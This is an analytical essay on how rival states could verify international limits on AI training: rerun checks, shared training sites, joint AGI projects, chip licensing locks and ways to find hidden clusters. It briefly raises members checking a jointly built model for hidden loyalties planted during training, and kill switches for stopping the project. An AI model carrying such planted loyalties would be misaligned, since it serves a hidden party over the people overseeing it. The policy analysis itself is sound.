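Lucid has announced these targets but no results. The power target would be too loose for a large site, because 10 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster is 10,000 chips, more than enough for secret training. The pilot is also tiny, and its 16 H100s would fall just below the size at which a cluster counts under MIRI's draft agreement. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system isn't ready for a treaty.

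The pilots are still useful, because researchers have tested these systems much less than they have designed them. According to Lucid, Amodo's review of the field rated the security of the rerun servers, the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track". Nobody had begun to attack a complete rerun system.

### When a rerun does not match

Rerunning honest work can give a different answer because computers round their results as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on the chips, the software and the number of requests that a chip processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tolerates such differences. It compares the text a model produced with the predictions of a trusted copy, and checks whether any difference is too large to be normal noise. The method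 is practical, but a Prover could hide information in differences small enough for the check to accept.

Cankaya wants to eliminate the differences instead. The Prover would record the chip type, exact weights, software versions, division of work among the chips, and number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes while a model is answering them, and it adds one whole number to each step's record. With this information, another machine can reproduce every rounding step, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for answers from a model with 4 billion weights, but the software isn't yet efficient, and exact reruns of frontier training would be a much larger task.

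The number of false alarms matters because a government has to act on the results. Suppose honest records fail the check 0.1 percent of the time and the Verifier draws 3,000 a month. An honest state would cause about three alarms a month, and a state that also falsified 0.1 percent of its records would cause about six. But an honest state would also cause six or more alarms by chance in about one month out of 12, so a single month's count would prove little. If honest records failed only once in a million draws, even one alarm would be strong evidence that something was wrong.

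Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the Prover can't produce a record, or the record doesn't match its commitment, the Prover fails the check outright. If the record matches but the rerun gives a different result, the Prover may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters in the sealed room produce different results, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. Either side could cause such faults on purpose, and the Verifier could use each one to leak one bit of information, so Cankaya would have the parties agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

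When a rerun doesn't match its record, the Verifier could begin by drawing more records from the same machines and period. An isolated malfunction would probably leave the other records intact. A Prover that had freed enough chips for secret training would have had to falsify many records, so the Verifier would soon find another false one. This would not work as well against a small violation, such as a single use of forbidden data, which could look exactly like an isolated malfunction.

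For disputes that software can't settle, Harack and colleagues suggest bringing in human assessors. The Prover would agree to what the assessors could see inside the neutral facility, and they would report only whether the work complied, one bit of information per judgment. Because a person's memory can't be wiped, the assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. Assessors would also help little with the largest disputes, because a training set can run to petabytes and a person could learn little about it beyond what the software had already reported.

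## Frontier training moved to a shared site

A neutral verification facility receives only samples of work done elsewhere, so its findings can be no more reliable than the equipment that recorded the work. The most ambitious proposals avoid this problem by moving the training into a building that both sides control. Rival states could each train their own models there, on separate chips and without seeing each other's work. Or they could run one joint project that trains models for every member. Proposals for a joint project usually also limit comparable training elsewhere.

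### Separate national runs in one building

Harack and colleagues see four advantages in putting large amounts of compute into neutral data centers. One is that the machines that rerun the work can sit beside the ones that did it, so the data doesn't have to be sent elsewhere. A state that trains at home, by contrast, has to send its sampled records abroad. Removing this step makes the system simpler and gives hackers fewer places to attack.

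The finished model still has to leave the building if its owner wants to use it elsewhere. Harack and colleagues suggest that the building's gateway could apply a two-key lock, like the one described earlier, to everything leaving the site, so the Verifier could again hold up a rival's model. Running the model inside the shared site would not remove the owner's dependence on the Verifier, because the model's answers would have to pass through the same gateway.

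The Verifier is also likely to trust a neutral site somewhat more than one the Prover runs, however open the Prover tries to be, because the Verifier's own guards would control the doors and the Prover couldn't simply send them home. Their presence would remove most of the need for chips to report their location. Washington, for example, wouldn't need to believe a Huawei chip's location report, because American guards would be standing outside the room that holds the chip. The two sides would still need recorded traffic and reruns, or reports from the chips, to learn what the chips are computing, but a shared site would make these checks easier to carry out.

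Using larger sites also means there are fewer to monitor, which reduces the cost. The saving depends on how much compute moves. A country that moved half its chips and left the rest in hundreds of domestic data centers would still need inspectors there.

Finally, moving chips abroad gives a state more to lose by leaving the agreement, because it could not take all its compute with it. Chip-level reports may reveal a violation, but they can't create this deterrent on their own, because the violator still has the chips.

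No government would move most of its compute abroad at once. Harack and colleagues suggest that states do it gradually and in lockstep, so that each step reassures the other side before the next. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes a similar exchange for companies and countries that pool their compute. One might commit 1 percent of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would then increase its share to 3 percent. They could also sign conditional commitments that bind nobody until enough others have joined.

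To move chips to a shared site in lockstep, the United States and China would need a common measure of what each had moved, and they would probably disagree about it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent. Suppose the United States had 10 million chips and China 2 million. If each moved 10 percent, the United States would be risking a million chips and China 200,000. If each instead kept moving the same number, China would run out of chips at home while the United States still had 8 million.

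The early steps would also do little to show that a country had stopped frontier training at home. If a frontier run needs 100,000 chips, a country with a million could still carry one out secretly until it had moved more than 90 percent of them. Inspectors would therefore have to keep monitoring the national sites for most of the transition.

Safeguards could also do more damage at a training site than at a verification facility. Harack and colleagues expect that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory in a neutral facility, in case someone attacks it. A false alarm at a verification facility would destroy copies of some records, while one at a training site could destroy months of a rival's work. The owner could keep encrypted backups elsewhere, but that would mean regularly sending the building's most valuable file off-site.

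A 2026 scheme called multi-sovereign deterrence would concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure facilities, starting with the largest existing training sites and perhaps merging them. An international organization would supervise all AI research above a compute threshold, lower the threshold as algorithms improved, and monitor every exchange between the AI systems and the outside world. It would also develop advanced models for members to use for approved purposes, which places the scheme between separate training runs and a common project.

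Members could stop a dangerous project without relying on the organization. About 30 percent of them, acting together, could switch off compute remotely. The sites would be far from cities so that a state could attack one as a last resort without killing many people. The low threshold for a shutdown makes it hard for a group of states to protect a dangerous project, but it also lets a minority, such as six members out of 20, halt a safe one. The remote off switch also requires some of the trust in hardware that a shared site would otherwise make unnecessary, because the switch is useful only if the host can't disable it and hackers can't trigger it.

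### One project for all members

In most plans for a common project, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would pool money, chips and researchers, and share the benefits.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Its members would ban such training everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium, with closed facilities, an isolated network and security clearances for the staff.

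Other plans use the name of CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the name, ranging from a safety institute to a joint developer of frontier models.

The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) summarizes an early version of a proposal by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, in which one facility would host frontier training and a separate agency would monitor countries' computing. The full paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), treats the CERN comparison as seriously flawed because particle physics has few military uses and frontier AI has many. Belfield prefers the example of the F-35 fighter program, in which the United States leads,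 allies share the costs, and each ally's access depends on its contribution.

Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, keeps the CERN name and hopes for a civilian project that every country eventually joins. It would first build data centers that can withstand the most capable attackers. The members would then work out how to make advanced AI safe, and only then pool their resources to make it more capable. Brundage expects these stages to overlap, but wants most of the security work done early, since rivals would otherwise steal whatever the project built.

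Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, models its proposed project on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. This "Intelsat for AGI" would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out.

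The four plans compare as follows:

| | Hausenloy and colleagues | Belfield | Brundage | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that joins the treaty | The United States, democratic allies and leading companies | A small group of countries and companies at first, then ideally every country | Nine founding countries; other countries and companies can buy in |
| Votes | No rules given | The United States decides; others can object or leave | Wider approval for riskier decisions, but no fixed formula | 52 percent for the United States; two-thirds for major decisions |
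| Location of compute | One neutral site, perhaps in Singapore, or fewer than ten linked labs | The United States | One or more highly secure sites | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Control of weights | The consortium, which vets research before sharing it | The project, which may pass copies to licensed bodies in member countries | The project; removal takes a visible decision by many people | Split among the founders; two-thirds must agree to unlock them |
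| Training elsewhere | Banned above a limit, perhaps 10²⁴ operations | No ban, but the project gets the best chips first | No ban at first | Members need approval above 10²⁷ operations |
| China | A possible leader of the project | Excluded | Unsettled, but may join once security is good enough | Invited, but not as a founder |

In Forethought's proposal, the founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to make routine decisions alone, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing its goals, would require two-thirds of the votes, and the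 nine founders together would have just enough, with 67 percent.

The United States might not need other members' votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent. Forethought's proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. That requirement would then be the only formal check on the United States, but the attached draft treaty omits it.

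The United States would keep control by design. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the benefits would come from giving other countries real influence over a few decisions, and that the United States would be more likely to accept such a deal. Belfield expects allies to have even less formal power, because consensus could cause deadlock and the United States would not want to lose a vote. Their influence would come from what they could withhold, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or access to Taiwanese factories.

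Forethought also proposes technical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights if technically feasible. Encryption protects a model less well in use than in storage, because chips ordinarily work on decrypted weights. Once the model was running in an American data center, the other founders would depend on confidential computing or their own guards to prevent the host from copying it. A shared project in one member's territory may therefore require as much trust in chips as separate training runs at neutral sites.

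### A rival outside the project

A project among allies provides no evidence about what a rival outside it is training. If China stayed out, the United States would still have to find Chinese chips and check what they were being used for, using one of the methods it would have used without the project.

Belfield accepts that China would stay out, and considers a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. The paper argues that an allied project could still reassure China about the United States. Several governments and companies would have to know when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of this on to Beijing. They could also share censored versions of their safety tests and eventually admit inspectors. A surprise attack would be harder to plan in secret if allies had to agree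 to it. These are advantages over a secret national project, but information would flow only from the allies to China.

Under Forethought's plan, a country outside the project that stayed below the limit of 10²⁷ operations would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. To qualify, a country must "verifiably" have kept to the limit, so the plan depends on a verification system that someone else would have to build. Members that want to exceed the limit would also have to accept oversight showing that the new model can't do much to automate AI research, which requires testing the model as well as counting its operations.

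The choice of limit affects how hard this verification would be. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would take about four months to reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations. MAGIC's suggested limit is a thousand times lower, the same as the cap in MIRI's draft agreement, and a single pod could reach it. Inspectors enforcing Forethought's limit could concentrate on very large sites, but far more training would remain outside the project. Both Forethought's and MAGIC's plans would let the limit change as algorithms improve, and more small sites could exceed a lower limit.

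Belfield wants to avoid a formal ban by having suppliers sell the most advanced chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. Private developers could still train smaller models or build on the project's models. Prioritizing the project in chip sales would work best on companies in allied countries, which depend on those suppliers, and less well on China, which Brundage describes as rapidly building its own chip supply chain.

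China could join Forethought's project, and the plan leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that easier. But China would get little control in return for giving up independent frontier training. The plan gives 10 percent of the votes to countries that follow its rules, and China's share of that would be about 1 percent of all votes if nearly every country qualified. Even if China also bought the whole 23 percent that is for sale, it would have about 24 percent, too little to block a major decision.

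Excluding China could be dangerous as well as uninformative. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond to a rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. Their argument concerns a single state's bid, but Beijing might see little difference between an American project and an American-led one. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, and that a UN-led project would be more likely to include it. It still prefers a coalition of democracies because it thinks a UN project would be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council.

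Projects that include neither rival are even less useful for this purpose, because they would leave the United States and China as uncertain about each other as before. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could train frontier models and protect its members' sovereignty. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a project that would begin with European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

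MAGIC is the only one of the four plans in which both rivals might lead from the start. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site partly because it has good relations with both. They set aside the plan's political feasibility and rely on members to verify each other's compliance with the ban. They expect cloud companies to enforce the ban because these companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. This tracking could catch a private developer, but not a government that owns the data center or can order the cloud company to stay silent.

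### What each form would have to verify

States that train separately in one building must show that their work follows the rules while keeping their weights, data and code secret from other tenants and from anyone who maintains the shared power and cooling. Harack and colleagues suggest leaving at least a few feet between a pod and other hardware, to make it harder to pick up signals from the chips. Such a site needs nearly everything a neutral verification facility needs, including committed records, reruns and secret tests.

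A common project removes much of this difficulty, since members can read the same code and examine the same data. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, because joint institutions usually give members enough information to show that their contributions aren't being misused. Their example is the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled industries central to its members' security and prosperity. The rating covers only what happens inside the project. A ban on training outside it is a rule on data center computing, which remains much harder to verify.

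Some secrecy would remain even at a shared site. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including everyone conflicts with keeping dangerous research secret, and suggest that many countries join the ban while few take part in the most advanced work. Countries without people inside would have to rely on the others' account of what the project was building. Brundage proposes dividing knowledge of the algorithms among different teams so that no single defector could take all of it, but warns that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

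The members would have to agree on what to build, whereas states running separate projects could mostly decide this for themselves. Brundage asks, for example, whether members would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. He is unsure whether to exclude military work or allow defensive projects. Forethought's draft treaty would forbid models loyal to a single country or person. Members would then have to check the finished model for hidden loyalties, since one member's engineers might have added them during training.

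The countries sharing the site would also have to agree on who may use the model. Users could send requests to a central site, which would keep the weights in one place. Belfield also considers passing the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, and compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under guard. Inspectors would have to make sure license holders didn't copy the model or retrain it for dangerous purposes. They would need to monitor data centers in every country that received a copy, which is much of the work that a single training site avoids.

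Brundage points out that a member with a secret AI program could also use its vote to slow the common project while its own caught up. Rules that require broad agreement make this easier, so the members most worried about American control would need especially good evidence that none of their partners was running a secret program.

### Monopoly, danger and practicality

A single project could give whoever controls it enormous power over other countries and over its own members' citizens. Belfield concedes that an allied monopoly would also reduce the number of Western frontier developers from perhaps four to perhaps one, with less experimentation and more bureaucracy. Belfield responds that rising costs are already concentrating frontier training in a few companies, and that a project run by several democratic governments would be harder to misuse than one run by a single government or company.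 Belfield ranks an allied project above both alternatives on legitimacy and safety, below a national project on security, and last on feasibility.

Brundage wants to separate the location of AI from power over it. Electric utilities are often monopolies, and governments require them to serve everyone. A common project could similarly keep its models in one place while governments and the public helped set the rules for their behavior. But a regulator can enforce rules on a utility because the state is stronger than the company. The state might not be stronger than an organization with the world's only superhuman AI, so the project's members would need a way to stop it from outside. Kill switches and the right to pause development are meant to let them do so, although, as with the 30 percent threshold, a check strong enough to stop abuse can also stop legitimate work.

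Separate national runs largely avoid this problem because each state keeps its own model and no new institution gains control of AI. But they do less to end the competition that makes states cut corners on safety.

Critics of MAGIC also warn that the exempt project might itself build the dangerous system the ban is meant to prevent. The reason for a ban is that nobody knows how to build very advanced AI safely, including companies, armies and international organizations. Countries will want to exceed the limit for their own purposes if it is low enough to exceed safely, and if exceeding it might be catastrophic, the project shouldn't do so either.

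Hausenloy and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that MAGIC would first try to match existing models with designs it could prove safe, and would stop if it failed. It would not try to build the most powerful AI as soon as possible, and with no competitors, it could wait. This is a reasonable answer if the danger depends on how people build a model as well as on how much compute they use. The plan also requires the project's leaders to stop when the evidence warrants it, even after their governments have spent vast sums on progress.

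The objection is harder for Forethought to answer, because larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because a bigger lead over competitors would make it easier to slow down at the most dangerous stages. That trade makes sense only if the project would use its lead to slow down.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that supporters must choose between a realistic project that does little for safety and a useful one that won't happen. The realistic project is a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies. One that greatly improved safety would probably require those companies to pause and merge, which their leaders would resist. The essay argues instead for a treaty that bans certain dangerous AI, followed by an inspection agency. In reply to a similar objection, Brundage argues that even a few companies and countries could achieve a lot together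 on security and safety. They might, but such a group would not give rival states the mutual assurance they need to limit training.

Supporters of open global investment, another alternative to a common project, also consider it more practical. Under this model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares around the world, including to rival governments, perhaps with a cap of 20 percent for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Supporters say this is close to how AI development already works, and that property law and stock markets have a track record that a new international institution would lack. The model could therefore start sooner, which matters if AGI is only a few years away.

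Shared ownership might make China less hostile to an American company's success, but supporters concede that China might continue its own projects even as a major shareholder. A 20 percent stake would give China a share of the profits and perhaps votes, but would not necessarily give its inspectors access to the company's data centers. The United States would learn nothing about training in China from this arrangement.

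## The case for chip-level verification

Guards at a shared site learn nothing about a cluster that a member has hidden elsewhere. A feature built into the chips could reveal or disable that cluster, because the feature goes wherever the chips go. This is the best reason to keep developing on-chip mechanisms, even though rivals have good grounds to distrust each other's chips.

### Continuous checks with fewer visitors

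Harack and colleagues rely mostly on off-chip devices but see advantages in putting checks inside the chip. Data center AI chips differ clearly from the chips in phones and cars, and they do the computing that an agreement would regulate. Their complexity makes them hard for a rival government to examine, but also hard for a smuggler or a small company to alter.

A chip can also report continuously. One method is the liveness ping, a coded challenge that the chip answers with its secret key. If it has to answer every few seconds, its owner has little time to alter it unnoticed. A missed answer wouldn't prove cheating, because chips often break. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites figures from Meta that work out to one hardware failure about every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a country with a million chips would have about 480 failures a day.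 The Verifier would have to tolerate most of them and ask to see the chips that stayed silent.

Reports from the chip could be more exact than outside measurements. Lucid's pilot aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent, whereas Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. They would start with secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved versions of its basic software. That software could sign a record of every job, so the operator couldn't leave one out. It would also have to recognize which data are a model's weights, a problem nobody has fully solved.

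Chip reports could also reduce the need for foreign staff in the building. Aarne (2025) argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that operators should be able to prove to outsiders how a data center is set up and what it is running. Processors can already prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Aarne would extend such proofs to the whole data center and combine them with tamper-evident cameras and records of who enters. A foreign government could then confirm that a model runs with the agreed safeguards without seeing the model's weights or keeping inspectors in the server hall. It would probably still need occasional visits, since Baker and colleagues call for random inspections unless the chips are fully tamper-proof.

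Aarne's proposal comes from a short talk, and it still needs research and common standards. But it has a commercial advantage over a treaty facility, because customers and regulators already want some of this evidence. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, compare it to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove a car's mileage. They also expect it to help exports, because a government might let chips go to more countries if the chips carried limits on their use. Those limits would apply in places where neither the United States nor China has inspectors.

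Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that companies will build the technology soon enough on their own. They propose a three-year public program costing about $30 million, roughly the price of 1,000 high-end chips, to produce a prototype that industry could develop further. They want it to start soon because the data centers built over the next few years will hold most of the world's future AI hardware.

### How much a hidden cluster could do

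Whether states need chip-level verification depends mainly on how much damage undeclared compute could do and how easily they could find it by other means. Scher and Thiergart suggest that locating compute may be a precondition for many other goals, such as monitoring AI development.

Suppose a government hides 5,000 chips, which would cost about $150 million at $30,000 each. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the peak speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and training uses 40 percent of that on average. The cluster then performs 2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, somewhat larger than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, would take about 579 days.

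That might seem slow enough to ignore, but training methods are improving. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that they become about six times more efficient each year. After one such year, the same cluster could get the same result in about 96 days. Other limits give very different times:

| Result equal to a run today of | With today's methods | With methods six times more efficient |
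|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the cap in MIRI's draft) | 6 days | 1 day |
| 10²⁶ operations | 579 days | 96 days |
| 10²⁷ operations (Forethought's limit) | 16 years | 2.6 years |

An agreement could therefore tolerate a few thousand missing chips for a while only if it set a high limit. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve all these times.

The sixfold rate is an estimate for a world without restrictions on research. Rahman, modeling an agreement like MIRI's, assumes that methods would improve by only 50 percent a year. At that rate, the 579-day run would still take 386 days a year later. A hidden project would also need chips for experiments and further training. But if the agreement held back everyone else, a government could wait much longer for its secret model without falling behind.

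### Locks that travel with the chip

Chip features could address hidden clusters in two ways. If most chips reported their location, a large group that stopped reporting would attract attention. The second, stronger option is licensing, in which a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid license. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would need regular confirmation that their owner was keeping the agreement. Without that confirmation, a hidden cluster would soon become useless, even if nobody found the building.

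Shorter licenses limit how much computing chips can do before they must be renewed. The 5,000 chips above could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations on a 30-day license, five times the cap in MIRI's draft, but less than 2 × 10²³ on a one-day license. Harack and colleagues suggest tying each renewal to a fresh challenge, so that an owner couldn't collect licenses in advance. But short licenses make every data center depend on a reliable licensing system, and a one-day interruption could stop hospitals' AI services as well as secret training.

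Whoever issues the licenses also gains power over the chips. Few governments would let a rival switch off their data centers, so Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the Prover issues its own licenses from a small, known set of machines. The Verifier watches all communication with those machines and learns which chips have sent renewal requests, but can't veto renewals. The Prover could keep spare licensing machines in secure places in case of sabotage. This version would probably be easier to negotiate because it gives up automatic enforcement.

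But locks have the same weaknesses as other on-chip features. Owners can't add them to many chips already in service, and neither the United States nor China could rely on a lock the other had made. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups but only moderately effective against states.

Baker and colleagues point out that even with locks, states would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by ordinary means such as satellite images and intelligence work.

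### Training spread over many small sites

A secret training run may not need one large building, because newer methods let groups of chips exchange results only occasionally. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with one exchange every 38 minutes.

Training runs using this technique have since grown. Rahman reports that Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion weights, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train this way. That is still about 200 times less than 10²⁶. Rahman's simulations suggest that much larger runs are feasible over ordinary internet connections, and that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much as it would in one cluster. Costs rise steeply beyond that. The simulations rely on experiments with far smaller models, so their figures for the largest runs are uncertain, though Rahman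 considers the general conclusion robust.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade this trend could make it impossible to detect frontier training by its physical traces. It calls this the strongest argument against governing compute at all. The argument is particularly damaging to proposals that rely on where the compute is located, since a country could join a shared site and still train a forbidden model in dozens of ordinary buildings at home.

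But scattered training uses more chips for the same result, which strengthens the case for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly recommends governing the chips themselves when a model answers requests from machines in several countries and no single site does enough of the work to regulate.

Governing chips may not require putting anything inside them, since inspectors can check a registry by sampling. On-chip reports would keep the registry current between inspections, which becomes more valuable as the number of sites grows.

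### Finding hidden chips without chip features

Supporters of shared sites answer that states already have many ways to find undeclared compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tests this claim by examining how small a hidden site would have to be to escape each method. It also reviews eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus mostly on controlling known sites, and less on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

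Registries and sales records can link most chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to a company. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, 200 times as many as in the hidden cluster above. Even a registry that covered 99.9 percent of those chips would miss about 20,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch's catalog of data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips.

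Supply-chain records should work better for new chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, one makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC does nearly all the advanced manufacturing. This concentration makes the factory-to-site tracking in MIRI's draft more realistic, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that states could stop production as a last resort. If the tracking worked, governments would need to search only for chips made before the agreement. But the paper doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the hardest part of the problem between rivals.

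Customs and banking records offer a partial check from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests looking for a surge in chip imports that a country's declared data centers can't explain, or for unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Customs data don't cover chips that a country makes and uses at home. Banking records are most useful in countries whose banks report to someone other than the government under suspicion.

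Satellites can find large data centers without the host's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Smaller sites use the same kind of cooling equipment as hotels and supermarkets. The cluster of 5,000 chips would use about 5 megawatts, so satellites might well miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt threshold is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

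Power records, if a government or its spies can obtain them, show the steady demand typical of data centers but not what the electricity is used for. The world has several hundred to more than a thousand data centers above 10 megawatts, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have similarly steady demand. A 5-megawatt site would have to be picked out from an even larger number of facilities. Power records are therefore more useful for checking a suspicious site than for finding one.

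Whistleblowers can reveal a site of any size and explain what it is for. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues note that such lists usually leave out construction and maintenance workers. Rewards can encourage people to come forward. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million in awards. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would protect AI whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

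But a government can select loyal staff, watch them and punish their families, which a bank can't do. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups and weak against states. Fewer people will also know about a project as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues would add regular staff interviews, which might expose inconsistent accounts even if nobody intended to talk.

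National intelligence agencies can combine all this evidence with intercepted messages and human sources. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than its own inspectors. But a government that discovers a hidden cluster this way may not be able to prove it exists without exposing its source, and other members may suspect that the government invented the evidence. The draft agreement helps somewhat by borrowing a rule from the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses. That rule forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

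A determined state could weaken any of these methods by disguising its sites, restricting its staff or tampering with equipment. Using several methods would still help. If three independent methods each had a 40 percent chance of finding a cluster, together they would have a 78 percent chance. In practice the methods might not be independent, because a state that controls its power company, customs records and press could weaken several at once.

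The supporters' answer is convincing for the largest clusters, but much less so for 5,000 chips or for training spread over many buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 chips, although they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A shared site combined with registries and satellites could therefore support an agreement with a high limit today. As methods improve, the agreement would need either much better records of every chip or features built into the chips.

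### Enclosures around ordinary chips

States could put ordinary chips inside tamper-resistant enclosures and get some of the benefits of on-chip features without having to trust the chips. In Ammann and Dalrymple's design, a separate "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip and controls the path data take to reach it. This processor can sign records of the chip's work, check the work against agreed rules and, if the parties want, block it. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases its secrets and disables the chip.

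The two sides then have to trust only the guarantee processor and the enclosure, which are simpler than the AI chip. Harack and colleagues add that this approach can work with older chips, which would help with the millions already in service. But somebody would have to fit and check all the enclosures, and false alarms could be expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand mistakenly disabled its chip each year, a country with a million chips would lose 1,000 annually, worth about $30 million.

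Larger enclosures would reduce the number of devices to check. Harack and colleagues consider a pod of dozens to hundreds of chips a natural unit, because the chips in it work on the same job. But technicians would have to open the enclosure whenever a part fails, probably with an inspector watching.

They also describe data centers in sealed shipping containers, mainly for armed forces that want to hide where their chips are. Both sides would examine the container before the owner took it to a secret location. It would then send regular proof that nobody had opened it, through the owner's own network so that the signals didn't reveal its position. If the signals stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

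Repairs would be awkward, because technicians couldn't open the container without another inspection. Suppose it held 100 chips, about as many as fit in a 12-meter container with their cooling, and 5 percent failed each year. About 86 would still work after three years, so the owner could install extra chips at the start. A bigger problem is that sensor readings might help a rival locate the container. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

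Containers of this size would be poorly suited to frontier training, since 100,000 chips would fill 1,000 of them, but they would suit running military models that are already trained. Harack and colleagues imagine an agreement that allows containers only for that purpose and keeps training in large data centers at known locations. If a state left the agreement, its rivals could threaten its training sites, but the state would still have enough hidden computing power to defend itself. That might make both sides less tempted to strike first.

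### Examining the equipment together

The United States and China would have to agree on who examines each enclosure, network monitor and sensor last. If American engineers approve a device and then hand it to Chinese engineers for private tests, the Americans can't be sure that it comes back unchanged. If the Chinese engineers approve it first, they have the same worry.

Harack and colleagues propose a hardware verification facility, a building that both sides secure and where their engineers examine equipment at the same time. Approved equipment would then go to each country's own data centers. Unlike a neutral verification facility, the building would handle no training records or model weights, so a security failure there would not immediately expose either side's models. However, it could let someone plant a flaw in equipment that later handles those models.

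The idea has a Cold War precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors needed a way to check missiles leaving a Soviet factory, and engineers had begun developing the equipment years before the governments signed. Harack and colleagues expect AI verification may likewise need new equipment that rivals design together.

The facility's workload would depend on how closely states wanted to monitor chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that the most precise off-chip methods might need a device for every chip. At that ratio, a facility that examined 2,000 devices a day would need nearly three years to examine all the devices for a country with 2 million chips. With one device for each rack of 72 chips, it would need two weeks, but the measurements would be less precise. The engineers could also examine most devices quickly and take apart only a random sample.

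Joint examination can't settle doubts about the AI chips themselves, so the facility would be most useful for simple monitoring devices and for enclosures that limit what an untrusted chip can do. After the equipment left the building, each side would still need tamper-evident packaging, and inspectors to watch the installation at the other's data centers.

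## What earlier shared and jointly inspected facilities achieved

There are precedents, most of them nuclear, for posting foreign inspectors at a facility's gate, examining equipment jointly and sharing ownership of a dangerous technology. They are most useful for showing what happened when relations between the governments involved broke down, because that is when a shared AI site would matter most.

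| Case | Who controlled the site | What outsiders could check |
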